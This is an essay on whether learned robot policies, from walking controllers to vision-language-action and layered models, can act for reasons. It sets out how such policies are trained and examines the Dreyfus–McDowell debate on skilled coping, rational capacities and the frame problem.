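# Whether Learned Robot Policies Can Be Rational Agents That Respond to Reasons

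## Learned robot policies and the question of reasons

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings, and any instructions from a person, into the robot's next movements. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. They supply recorded examples of a task, or let the robot attempt the task many times and score the attempts, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network until the robot's movements are good enough. These policies now control robot arms, two-armed wheeled robots, humanoids and drones.

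Philosophers of action distinguish acting for a reason from merely being caused to move. Someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast acts for a reason, but a barometer needle that moves ahead of the same storm does not. Learned policies are hard to classify. Every movement of the robot has a physical explanation, as the needle's does, in terms of sensor readings and arithmetic. Yet the movements also vary with features of the scene that a person would cite as reasons, and before the robot moves, some recent systems output an English sentence that reads much like a reason.

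A robot clearing a table might reach for a cup, find it full, and leave it. A waiter who did the same could explain that he left the cup because it was full. Whether that explanation is true of the robot in the same sense depends partly on how the robot works and partly on what it is to act for a reason.

### How engineers train a policy

Roboticists write a policy as a function:

π(a | o, l)

Here o is the observation, usually the robot's camera images and current joint angles, l is an instruction in words, such as "clear the table", and a is an action. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability of action a given that observation and instruction. A policy yields probabilities because there is usually more than one acceptable way to pick up a cup. Some policies take no verbal instruction, so their expressions omit l.

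An action in this sense may be just a target position for each joint over the next fiftieth of a second. Most current policies output a short run of these targets at once, which engineers call an action chunk. Two minutes of table-clearing at that rate takes 6,000 targets. An onlooker would call leaving the cup one action, but it consists of many consecutive targets.

The network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, usually written θ. Training is the search for good weights, and there are two main ways to do it.

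The first is imitation. People operate the robot by remote control while a computer records what the sensors registered and what the operator made the robot do. Training then looks for the weights that maximise

E [ log π(a | o, l; θ) ]

where E is the average over all the recorded moments. In words: take each moment in the recordings, look up the probability that the network gives to the movement the operator actually made, and adjust the weights so that this probability goes up. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the average suffers badly wherever the network treats as almost impossible something that an operator did. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give this as the usual objective for the robot models discussed below. For smooth movements they use a related method, flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into a run of joint targets by a series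 of small corrections.

Suppose the operators left full cups alone, presumably because the coffee would spill. The recording contains the image and the movement but not the reason. The training objective would have the same value if the operators had left those cups because somebody was still drinking, or because a supervisor had told them to. A policy can therefore learn to reproduce the pattern perfectly even though nothing in its training depended on why the pattern was sensible.

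The second way is reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. Engineers write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step. The robot then acts, usually in a simulator, and training looks for the weights that maximise

E [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the average runs over attempts that the policy itself has produced. After each batch of attempts the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others.

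Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each cup that reaches the tray and −5 for a spill. If it spills three full cups in ten, the average reward for carrying one is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while the reward for leaving it is 0, so training pushes the policy towards leaving full cups. If a steadier robot spills only one in ten, the average reward for carrying one is +0.5, and training pushes the policy towards carrying them. The badness of a spill enters training as a number that an engineer chose, but the reward function normally plays no part after training. The trained weights produce movements that scored well during training, and they need not represent a spill as something worth avoiding.

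In practice, engineers mix their sources of data. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on demonstrations, failed attempts and runs by earlier policies, and labeled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. An operator can then prompt the model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The network has learned which kinds of movement people scored as a 5.

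Once the robot is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. Its input changes from moment to moment and includes the observation, the instruction, and any earlier images or text still in its context. If the robot leaves a full cup on Tuesday and carries one on Wednesday, the input must have differed, unless the change was due to chance.

A policy's behavior can still vary a good deal when its weights are fixed. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on twelve sets of robot tasks. Before the tests, the model processed the training demonstrations for each task and produced a package of notes, reference motions and small programs, which the researchers then froze. On four humanoid tasks, this package raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% without changing any weights. Weights also need not stay fixed. In March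 2026, Physical Intelligence, which makes the π models, announced a method for fast online reinforcement learning on top of a robot model, and since October it has let outside users train its models further on their own data.

### Three kinds of system

The simplest learned policies relevant here neither take in nor produce language. A walking policy trained by reinforcement learning typically receives joint angles, the tilt of the body and a commanded speed, and outputs joint targets many times a second. The reward favours keeping to the commanded speed and penalises falls. Flying policies are trained in a similar way. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, won races against three human champions in June 2022. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues had trained its control policy in simulation, rewarding it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view,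 and penalising crashes. Some robots now combine a fast walking controller with a larger model. In one of the trials in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra directed a humanoid's work with objects while a separate high-frequency controller handled locomotion.

A vision-language-action model starts as a network already trained on images and text, mostly from the web. Engineers then train it to take camera images and a verbal instruction and output movements. One example is π0.5, from April 2025. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other robots and captioned pictures. They tested the model in three real homes that were not in the training data, with commands such as "place the dishes in the sink", and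 the robots consistently succeeded at tasks that took two to five minutes. In mock homes, a version trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as one trained on the test homes themselves, so memorising kitchens does not fully explain the result.

π0.5 also has an intermediate step that bears on the question of reasons. The model first outputs a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the cup", and then outputs the movement. If l̂ stands for the subtask, the full calculation is

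π(a, l̂ | o, l) = π(a | o, l̂) × π(l̂ | o, l)

The first factor on the right contains l̂ but not l, so once the model has produced the subtask, the original instruction has no further influence on the movement. A waiter picks up the cup in order to clear the table. In π0.5, whatever corresponds to that "in order to" lies wholly in the step that produces the subtask, and the part that moves the arm uses only "pick up the cup" and the camera images. This is a design choice that later models need not share. The prompt for π0.7 contains the overall task as well as the subtask, and may also contain a generated picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards.

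π0.5 uses one network for both steps. A layered system, the third kind, usually divides them: a slower model produces plans or thoughts in words and a faster policy moves the body. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) a team at Google DeepMind describes two such models. The upper one, which the team calls the orchestrator, breaks a task into steps and checks when each step is complete. The lower one is a vision-language-action model that carries the steps out. Given the instruction to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator may look up the weather forecast and send down an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The lower model breaks this up again, into picking up the jacket, and sometimes into single motions such as closing the gripper. With its "thinking" mode on, it outputs such a description in English before the movement and keeps it in its context. One recorded trace names the next step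 as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and follows this with a list of arm and wrist motions.

In this mode, the model generates text, which the engineers call "thinking", before it outputs a movement. The team found that this improved progress on tasks with several steps, and they say it also lets people inspect what the robot is about to do. That second benefit depends on whether the text affects the movement, which experiments would have to test. Calling the text "thinking" doesn't show whether anything in the robot weighs a reason.

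The layered design has since become common. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, lists more than a dozen families of models for the upper layer and holds that tests of the whole system must show whether any of them is useful. Google DeepMind's successor appeared in July 2026. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada 2026), the new action model controls an entire humanoid, which can walk to a table, pick up a watering can, carry it a few steps and set it in a bin on a low shelf. The company announced a further version of the action model in November (Parada 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

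The demonstrations make the robots look more reliable than they are in tests. Parada offers sealing a ziplock bag as an example of what the July model can do. In the company's own tests, reported in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the humanoid sealed the bag 40% of the time. It screwed in a light bulb in 36% of trials and unscrewed one in 92%. With a different pair of hands, it picked up objects from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. A two-armed robot with simple grippers succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time.

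General-purpose models can now compete seriously with purpose-built ones. Given the demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps, Astra reached 81.9% and 87.3% on two demanding sets of manipulation tasks. In another setup, Astra reviewed and corrected the movements that π0.5 proposed before the robot made them. This worked better than using either model alone, but required a lot of computation. On real robots, Astra did well at grasping objects on a table and much less well with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. It often failed to determine whether a step had succeeded, and in a simulated household it could lose track of the side effects of its actions, such as a refrigerator door left open.

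The full cup is a roughly realistic case for such machines. A robot of late 2026 could well leave a full cup alone, though it could also knock one over. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) uses the moment to stop pouring coffee into a cup as its example of an event that the upper model must find in a video. It reports 91.3% accuracy at finding such moments, and 57.4% on the harder task of sorting video frames into five bands of progress through a task.

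### Three things called "the reason"

Someone who asks for the reason why the robot left the cup may want any of three things.

People who ask why a robot moved may want to know what caused the movement. In this sense we can easily speak of a robot's reasons, as Sandis (2021) points out in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*. He distinguishes two kinds of cause. A structuring cause explains why the machine is set up to respond as it does, and we find it by learning how people programmed the machine. A triggering cause sets off the response on a particular occasion, and we find it in the machine's surroundings. For a learned policy, the training history must take the place of programming, since no engineer wrote code about full cups. The structuring cause is then the demonstrations or rewards, together with the procedure that turned them into weights. The triggering cause might be the light from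 the coffee's surface that reached the camera.

Or they may want to know what counted in favour of leaving the cup. Philosophers call such a consideration a normative reason, and T. M. Scanlon made "counts in favour of" the standard phrase for describing it. The fact that the cup was full counts in favour of leaving it, because a moving cup may spill. Other considerations can outweigh this reason. If the table is about to collapse, for example, it is better to move the cup. Normative reasons depend on the situation, so a robot that never detected the coffee would still have had a reason to leave the cup.

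Finally, they may want to know the consideration for which the robot acted, if there was one. This is the sense of "reason" in dispute. Sandis distinguishes it from causal explanation with an example. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, his oversleeping explains his absence, but it is not a consideration on which he acted. If he oversleeps constantly and sees a doctor about it, his oversleeping is a reason for which he goes. Sandis assumes only that the reasons for which people act are at most some of the reasons why they act. He asks whether robots can act in light of considerations that they take to favour what they do, which he calls agential reasons. He thinks the answer is important because people may hand weighty decisions over to machines.

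Much depends on what "take to favour" means. If taking a fact to favour an action requires a judgement that the agent could state and defend, few machines could qualify, and perhaps few waiters in the middle of a busy shift. Many more could qualify if the fact only has to guide the action in a suitably flexible way. It is also disputable whether a system trained to imitate people can "act", because it may not be an agent at all.

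### What the full cup leaves open

Some versions of the scene are easy to rule out. Suppose that in all the demonstrations the full cups happened to be on coasters, and the policy learned to leave any cup that was on a coaster. The robot leaves this full cup, but it would also have left an empty one on the same coaster. The cup's being full is a good normative reason for leaving it, but it does not explain why the robot did so. If the reasons for which one acts must be among the reasons why one acts, the cup's being full was not the robot's reason. One could test for this by moving the coaster and seeing whether the robot still leaves the cup.

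In another version, the cup's being full does cause the robot to leave it, but in the wrong way. The full cup is so heavy that the load on the wrist passes a safety limit, and a cut-out freezes the arm before the cup leaves the table. The cup's being full is also a good reason to leave it, yet nobody would say the robot left it for that reason. Donald Davidson made the general point in 1973 with a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope. The wish so unnerves him that he loosens his hold, but he does not let go for that reason. So something can be a good reason for an action and also cause it without the agent acting for that reason.

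The case worth debating has neither defect. The robot takes empty cups and leaves full ones of many shapes, whether or not they are on coasters. Its policy is working normally, and the network's response to the coffee turns the arm away. A layered system may also have output the sentence "the cup is full, leave it" just beforehand. Was the cup's being full the robot's reason for leaving it, or only a cause of what the robot did?

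Some philosophers deny that a robot must be conscious to respond to reasons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity without any conscious experience could still act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons. If she is right about the moral case, which looks like the more demanding one, a lack of consciousness would not prevent a robot from leaving a cup for a reason either. In any case, the four main positions disagree about the relation between skill, reason and other people, not about consciousness.

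Hubert Dreyfus held that a skilled waiter absorbed in his work leaves the full cup without acting on any reason, because the situation draws the right movement out of him. On his account, the comparison with the waiter is therefore misleading. John McDowell answered that the waiter exercises his capacity to respond to reasons as reasons when he perceives and moves, even if he gives the matter no thought. On this view, a robot without that capacity could at best do something that looks the same from outside. Other philosophers hold that a system responds to reasons to the extent that it would act differently if the reasons were different, so a robot may do so to some extent. On the fourth view, acting for reasons is a standing that people have among others who can ask them to justify what they do, and examining the robot's network could not by itself show that the robot has it.

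## Dreyfus: skilled action without reasons

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) taught philosophy at Berkeley and spent much of his career arguing that philosophers and computer scientists wrongly assumed that intelligent people think first and move afterwards. He drew his alternative from phenomenology, the study of lived experience, and especially from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In his account of "skilled coping", people who are good at something mostly do it without thinking, and do it better that way.

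Dreyfus (2006), in *Overcoming the myth of the mental*, compared human knowledge to a building. He complained that philosophers such as McDowell describe the conceptual upper floors and ignore the ground floor, where adults get around using bodily skills they share with animals and infants. A policy that turns camera images into joint movements seems to be a candidate for this kind of skill. But if Dreyfus is right, nobody exercising such skills acts for reasons, so even a robot that matched the absorbed waiter perfectly would not be acting for reasons.

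### From rules to skill

*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus 2002) begins its case with how adults learn, following a driver and a chess player through five stages. A novice applies rules about features recognisable without experience. The learner driver changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour, and the chess beginner memorises a value for each piece and makes any exchange that gains more value than it loses. An advanced beginner has met enough examples to recognise things that nobody can define for him, such as the sound of a straining engine or a weakened king's side. He can then follow maxims that mention them.

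Competence, the third stage, is unpleasant. The learner now notices more than he can deal with, so he has to choose a plan that determines what he will ignore. A competent driver who leaves the freeway too fast considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, then decides whether to lift his foot off the accelerator or brake. No instructor told him to choose that plan, so he feels responsible for it. He is relieved if he gets round the curve and shaken if he starts to skid. Dreyfus thinks that further progress depends on this emotional involvement, and that a learner who stays detached to avoid the risk stops improving. Successes and failures that matter to the learner strengthen some responses and inhibit others, until he responds to situations directly instead of following rules.

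A proficient driver sees that he is going too fast for a wet bend but still has to work out what to do, whereas an expert eases off the accelerator by the right amount without having to work this out. Dreyfus attributes the expert's skill to long practice, which has divided situations that once looked alike into smaller and smaller classes, each with its own response. He cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position, and notes that excellent players can play almost as well when moving every five to ten seconds, which leaves little time for analysis.

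Dreyfus argues that the rules are too crude to produce what the expert does, so the expert can't still be following them, only faster and unconsciously. A tennis player may once have learned to hold her racket perpendicular to the court. Practice has since adjusted her swing to the ball, the court and her opponent far more finely than that rule could, and she can't say what angle she now uses. If she gave the old rule as her reason, she would be wrong about what guided her arm.

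Imitation training produces a policy that resembles Dreyfus's expert. The policy has no rule about full cups, only weights that pair finely discriminated inputs with movements. But it never passed through the earlier stages, and it was trained by maximising a number rather than through the relief and dismay that Dreyfus's learner felt.

### What draws the hand

Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, distinguishes affordances from solicitations. A door affords going out to any creature of the right size and skill, whether or not it wants to leave. A solicitation arises only in the course of what someone is doing. When someone gets up to leave the room, for example, the doorknob draws her hand into the shape that will fit it. A full cup affords lifting at any time, but on Dreyfus's view, whether it draws a waiter's hand depends on the work he is absorbed in.

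Merleau-Ponty calls the hand's relation to the doorknob motor intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something or aimed at it, as a belief is about the weather. The hand is directed at the doorknob and can succeed or fail, but the person doesn't need to think of the knob to guide it. Dreyfus objects that McDowell recognizes only two possibilities, a meaningless bodily movement and an action done for a reason, and that reaching for the doorknob is neither.

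Dreyfus asks how a movement can aim at something that nobody has in mind. He compares the puzzle to the children's game in which one player guides another by saying "hot" or "cold", where the searcher need not know the goal but the player giving the clues must. His answer draws on Merleau-Ponty's idea of maximal grip. People looking at a painting move back and forth until they can take in both the whole and the details. They sense a tension that eases as they approach the right distance, though they could not have specified that distance beforehand.

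Dreyfus based his account of the brain mechanism on the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who studied smell in rabbits. On Freeman's model, learning gives the brain's possible states something like a landscape of hills and valleys, and activity moves down towards the nearest valley without needing a representation of the end point. Dreyfus allows that such a valley could be called a representation in a very weak sense, because it incorporates past experience and leads to action. The weights of a trained policy are representations in at least that sense.

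In Dreyfus's favourite examples, the self also seems to be absent. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote that when he runs after a streetcar there is no "I" in his experience, only a world of things that attract and repel. Dreyfus once heard a chess grandmaster say that under extreme time pressure he sometimes finds his arm making a move before he has taken in the position. Gehrman and Schwenkler write in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence* that Dreyfus loved to cite the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later.

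Dreyfus did not extend this to everything people do. He says there is always an "I" that plans and begins the overall action, such as eating dinner or going for a walk. So the waiter may clear the table for a good reason, such as that new guests are waiting. But Dreyfus denies that the waiter has reasons for the activity that makes up the clearing, including, if he is absorbed enough, the swerve of his hand past the full cup. This division roughly matches the one between subtask and movement in π0.5.

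### The argument against McDowell

Dreyfus does not number his steps, but the argument he needs is this:

1. A fully absorbed person experiences no object as being such and such, and no self who is acting.
2. To act for a reason, a person needs something that she can think about and that counts in favour of what she does.
3. Therefore, a fully absorbed person does not act for reasons.

To support the claim about experience, Dreyfus borrows a contrast from Heidegger. A carpenter who notices that her hammer is too heavy for the job has a thought about the hammer, and can give its weight as her reason for fetching another. While the work goes well, the hammer "withdraws", in Heidegger's word, and she hammers without any such thought. Dreyfus describes the doorknob in the same way. He takes account of it without seeing it as a doorknob, and he denies that attending to it would reveal something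 he had already been seeing implicitly.

Joseph Schear, who edited a volume of essays on the debate, has made the claim about reasons explicit. Reasoning needs a definite topic. For "the cup is full" to be the waiter's reason, he must be able to single out the cup and think of it as full. If he experienced only a pull to the left, his experience would contain nothing he could cite to justify what he did, even afterwards.

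The conclusion does not quite follow, because the first premise describes what an absorbed person experiences, whereas the conclusion is about what guides her. Something might guide her without her experiencing it. McDowell holds roughly this view, that rational capacities remain active in absorbed action whether or not anybody notices them. Dreyfus suspects that this is a category mistake. People exercise a capacity on particular occasions, and it doesn't follow that the capacity is operating the rest of the time, just as someone who knows French is not speaking it while she sleeps. Dreyfus can find no argument that takes McDowell from "sometimes exercised" to "always operative", and he is entitled to ask for one. But his point doesn't settle whether rational capacities are inactive in absorbed action.

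Dreyfus argued that the idea of an ego implicitly monitoring skilled action is idle. If an ego had been monitoring the performance all along, paying attention should not make the performance worse, but in general it does. His main example was Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees who could no longer reliably make the easy throw to first base, although he could still manage harder plays that gave him no time to think. Dreyfus blamed thinking, while McDowell offered the more specific explanation that Knoblauch had begun to treat the parts of a throw as separate things to do. Dreyfus accepted this explanation in a footnote, but still maintained that ordinary self-monitoring, even noticing that things are going well, is enough to disrupt the flow of skilled action.

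Even if Dreyfus is right that attention disrupts skilled action, it doesn't follow that skilled action is done without reasons. A pianist may stumble when she attends to her fingers, yet she can play quietly because a child is asleep next door without that reason disrupting her playing. Dreyfus could answer that the quietness belongs to the overall action, which he already grants is done for reasons. But she plays every keystroke quietly, so it is hard to say where the overall action stops and mere coping begins. The same is true of a waiter who is taking care not to spill anything.

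### Do experts stop thinking?

Barbara Montero, a philosopher who has also danced ballet, denies that experts perform best when they stop thinking. From her own dancing and conversations with other dancers, she describes performers who deliberate about how to respond to the music and whisper instructions to themselves, such as "stretch-lift-whoosh". She says performances on autopilot lack spark and bore the dancer. She also points out that Knoblauch never claimed that thinking caused his trouble.

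Dreyfus allows that chess grandmasters calculate, but he claims that their calculation rests on an intuitive grasp of the position, for which they have no reasons. Montero and the chess player Cory Evans reply that this grasp is itself entirely rational. Evans, who specialises in very fast games, thinks that a player with half a second left may still deliberate. The grandmaster who said his arm moved first might have been speaking figuratively, or carrying out a move he had planned earlier.

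When Garry Kasparov played several opponents at once, he had less time for each move, and his playing strength fell from 2,750 to 2,646 rating points. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon considered this a slight drop and inferred that time to calculate makes little difference. Other psychologists replied that such a drop would have moved the world's strongest player of the day to about sixtieth place. Both descriptions of the drop are accurate. Recognition probably accounts for most of a player's strength, and calculation helps to separate the champion from the sixtieth-best player. If so, Dreyfus is wrong that the very best players act without thinking.

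Dreyfus's view is more plausible for everyday actions and the fine details of movement. Hardly anyone deliberates about turning a doorknob, and Montero's evidence concerns elite performers who are trying to improve. Research on sport also suggests that experts know less about their own movements than they think. Many cricket batsmen are sure that they keep their eyes on the ball, but experiments show that they don't. College golfers remembered less than novices did about the mechanics of their movements, and more about higher-level aspects. So an expert may know what she is doing and why, but be unable to explain the details that make it work. This supports Dreyfus about the exact angle of the racket, but not about the full cup, which the waiter could easily mention.

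Dan Zahavi objects to Dreyfus's view that the self is missing from absorbed coping. In *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority* (2012), he asks whether absorbed coping is an experience at all. Dreyfus sometimes writes as if it were not, for instance when he likens Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers, or says that a pilot following a radio beacon has no experience of it as long as the plane stays on course. If absorbed coping is not an experience, a phenomenologist has nothing to describe. If it is, then there is something it is like for the person who has it, and Zahavi argues that this already involves a minimal awareness of oneself. A runner's running is present to her as she lives through it, in a way that it could not be to a bystander, even when she is not watching herself run.

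Zahavi adds that Dreyfus misreads the philosophers he relies on. Sartre kept the ego out of unreflective experience, but he also insisted that all consciousness is conscious of itself. Heidegger held that our experiences do not pass us by like foreign things. Zahavi also asks how Dreyfus could know that reflection falsifies absorbed experience, since checking this would require access to the experience without reflection.

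This counts heavily against Dreyfus's statement that the absorbed person is not aware of herself even in some minimal way, but it does not show that she acts for reasons. Zahavi thinks that infants and various animals have the same basic self-awareness without having concepts. Dreyfus could therefore give up his claim about the self and still hold that absorbed action is done without reasons, as long as absorbed experience contains nothing that one could think about. The objection also makes his account harder for robots to satisfy, because if coping is an experience, a machine that moves well but experiences nothing is not coping in Dreyfus's sense.

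### What he asked of machines

Outside philosophy, Dreyfus is best known for his attacks on artificial intelligence, which began in the 1960s. He attacked programs that stored facts and rules as symbols, but he was friendlier to neural networks. He was interested in how experience changes a network's connections, so that it responds to similar inputs with similar outputs without storing or looking up memories of past cases. He thought skill might work like this in the brain, and he noted that researchers were already working on reinforcement learning, which would not need a trainer's examples.

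Hubert Dreyfus worried about the word "similar", because any two situations resemble each other in indefinitely many ways. If a policy leaves in place cups that stand on coasters, one can say either that it has failed to generalise from the full cups in its training or that it has been sorting cups by coaster all along. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had argued more generally, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), that a designer can restrict a network to the right sort of generalisation for one context, but the network then exhibits the designer's intelligence and lacks the common sense to adapt to another context.

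People mostly generalise in similar ways, and Dreyfus attributes this to their bodies. Their brains share a design that allows the same range of responses. Because their bodies have the same shape, they encounter things in a similar order and with similar frequency, so everyone notices early and often what lies within reach. People also find the same sorts of outcomes satisfying, whereas in reinforcement learning the researcher defines success. A network with no up or down, front or back, or emotional response to failure would almost certainly miss the similarities that people see, and they would find it "hopelessly stupid".

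Robots now have part of what Dreyfus asked for. A policy can learn in a real or simulated body with a front and a back, and that body helps to determine what the policy encounters and when. Vision-language-action models also have a source of human similarities that Dreyfus did not consider. The photographs and descriptions in their training data reflect what people group together, whatever the robots' own bodies are like. π0.5 could tidy homes absent from its training data, which suggests that it has learned some of these similarities. This does not prove that the model sorts kitchens as people do, because two ways of sorting can agree on every test so far and differ on the next.

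In 2007 Dreyfus came close to endorsing a particular algorithm. In a note, Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, supplements Freeman's model with a form of reinforcement learning called actor-critic. The actor chooses movements. The critic learns to estimate V(s), the total reward to expect from a situation s onwards. After each step the algorithm computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the estimate stands at 0.8 while a robot carries a cup level, and falls to 0.3 when the cup tilts, before any reward or penalty has arrived. With γ at 0.99, δ is about −0.5. Things are going worse than the critic predicted, and the algorithm makes that tilt less probable in future.

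Dreyfus was attracted to the idea that a brain of this kind could detect a change for the worse without any picture of the goal. In his example, a rabbit approaches a carrot. If the carrot turns out to be inaccessible, the expected reward drops, and the rabbit's brain switches to another response, such as dragging the carrot. In a note to his reply to McDowell, Dreyfus also accepts, in line with such models, that consciousness becomes involved only once the brain has detected something going wrong. The equation doesn't support this claim, because it has no term for consciousness. Engineers also usually leave out the critic when they deploy a trained policy, because only training requires it. A walking robot therefore normally lacks the signal that something is going wrong, which in Dreyfus's account brings a person out of absorption.

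### The problem of relevance

Dreyfus's most persistent objection to artificial intelligence concerned the frame problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in a context. The term originally referred to a narrower problem, which was how a program that stores descriptions of the world can determine which stored facts still hold after something changes. If a robot moves a cup, the coffee moves with it and the table does not, but a program that had to check every fact in its memory after each change would be too slow to be useful.

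Marvin Minsky, who headed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, proposed to store descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each with the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that this leads to a regress, because the program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party, which requires another description of which features of the scene are relevant, and so on. Wheeler quotes an earlier example from Dreyfus, in which a program must already have recognised a face to pick out two dots in a picture as eyes. To recognise the face, it must separate hair and shape from shadows, and what is relevant to that depends on a still wider context.

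Some engineers took up ideas close to Dreyfus's, but their work did not satisfy him. Rodney Brooks built robots that kept checking their sensors instead of relying on a stored model of the world, which could go out of date. Dreyfus called this an important advance but compared the robots to ants, because they responded to a few fixed features and learned nothing. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by reacting to things according to their role at the moment, such as a block of ice close enough to kick. Dreyfus objected that the programmers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game.

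Dreyfus argued that people do not face the problem because what they have learned changes how things look to them. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners, attends to the marks on the board, and opens the windows when the room gets too warm. She does not have to work out that writing on the board does not affect the windows. Merleau-Ponty used the term "intentional arc" for this loop, in which experience keeps refining how a person sees what a situation requires.

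Wheeler finds the proposal incomplete until someone explains how a machine could have such a loop. He distinguishes acting fluidly within a context from adapting to new contexts when nobody can say in advance how many there will be. He thinks representations tied to a particular action may help with fluid action within a context, whereas Dreyfus wanted no representations at the basic level.

Learned policies escape the regress in one respect, because they do not search a store of facts for the relevant ones. The whole image goes into the network, and training has already determined how much each part affects the movement. This often works in a familiar context, but it can go wrong, as when a policy has learned to rely on coasters.

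New contexts are harder for learned policies. Dreyfus's example was a man betting on a horse. He can see that it matters if the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just fought with the owner, though nobody told him to look out for either. A current language model could probably name such considerations if asked, but it is less certain that a robot would notice one in the middle of a task. When GPT-6 Astra lost track of a refrigerator door it had left open, it faced a problem very like the original frame problem.

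Dreyfus saw an obstacle that would remain even if engineers solved all this. He argued that what people find significant depends on their needs, the size of their bodies, how they move, and how they and their culture understand themselves. To act intelligently in the human world, a program would therefore need a model of a body very much like a human one, with human desires, pleasures and pains, and he thought there was no chance of anyone producing it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had described a similar requirement, which included emotions and vulnerability to injury.

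The demand treats telling what matters to people and having things matter to oneself as one requirement. Dreyfus thought that the first required sharing people's needs, but models trained on human data now do it fairly well without hunger or pain. He also thought that things matter to rabbits, which do not share human culture, so a robot would not need to be very human for things to matter to it. Training on human data does not show that anything matters to a robot, and later writers have made separate arguments based on need and vulnerability.

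### The three systems against his conditions

A walking or flying policy comes closest to Dreyfus's ground floor. It has no plan in words, and it keeps correcting departures from balance or from its course, much as Dreyfus's tennis player moves to relieve a felt tension. It learned by acting in a body, if usually a simulated one. But engineers decided what counted as success, and once they fix the weights, the intentional arc stops, so a robot that slips on ice today will still have the same policy tomorrow. Like Brooks's robots, such a policy is also limited in what can be relevant to it. Swift had to deal with gates and its own flight, and little else.

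Vision-language-action models do better on relevance and worse on embodiment, because most of π0.5's training examples came from sources other than the robot it controls, such as other robots and captioned images. These models have a counterpart to the distinction between an affordance and a solicitation. In π(a | o, l), the same image o leads to different movements a under different instructions l, so how a cup affects the arm's movement depends on the robot's current task. Dreyfus would add that a person feels drawn to act, which the formula cannot express.

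The layered system places a planner above a policy, much as Dreyfus places deliberation above skilled coping, but it uses deliberation differently. Dreyfus says that people deliberate only when coping is blocked, and only against a background of continued coping. The planner sets the steps from the start and checks them throughout, which makes the robot more like his competent driver than his expert. The planner can also detect when the policy is failing, though not yet reliably, since planners still often misjudge how far a task has progressed.

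Dreyfus also has to explain what makes coping a person's own, since a person in flow is in a way passive, like someone whose arm moves because of an electrode in the brain. He says that the person in flow lets the situation move her and can stop if she wills to. In his reply to McDowell, he writes that his coping is "mine in that I can break off doing it", and that he therefore takes responsibility for it. A walking policy fails this test because it relies on an operator or another program to change the commanded speed. A safety cut-out that freezes the arm doesn't pass either, just as a cramp that stopped the tennis player would not be her decision to stop. The layered system comes closest, because its upper model can halt the lower one halfway through a movement. However, whether the robot then stops because it wills to is in dispute, and nothing in the design amounts to taking responsibility.

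This condition also raises a problem for Dreyfus's charge against McDowell. Dreyfus says that the tennis player's ability to stop makes the whole rally hers, even though she is not exercising that ability while she plays on. So a capacity can affect what someone is doing even when she is not exercising it. He could answer that the ability only has to be available, not operating. But she would not stop at random. If she would stop for a child who had run on to the court but not for a passing shadow, then she was already sensitive to the difference while she was absorbed, and the child's safety would be her reason for stopping.

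## McDowell: rational capacities at work in perception and action

On John McDowell's view, a tennis player who would stop for a child but not for a shadow has her rational capacities at work throughout the rally, even while she thinks only about the ball. McDowell (born 1942), who taught at Oxford and later at Pittsburgh, came to this view while trying to explain how thoughts can be about the world at all. In *Mind and World* (1994), he argued that the capacities people use in making judgements are already at work in what they see and hear, and he suggested in passing that something similar holds for what they do. Dreyfus attacked both claims, and many of McDowell's examples of bodily skill come from his replies to Dreyfus.

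### The Myth of the Given

A person who believes that a cup is full is right or wrong depending on how things are with the cup. McDowell calls this answerability to the world, and he thinks that nothing without it would be a thought. McDowell (2000), in *Reason and Nature*, gives a compact version of his argument about what experience must then be like. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs are answerable to the world only if experience can give people reasons for or against them.
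2. A bare causal impact, such as light striking the retina, gives nobody a reason for anything.
3. Therefore, experience is more than a bare causal impact, and must already draw on the conceptual capacities that people exercise in judging.

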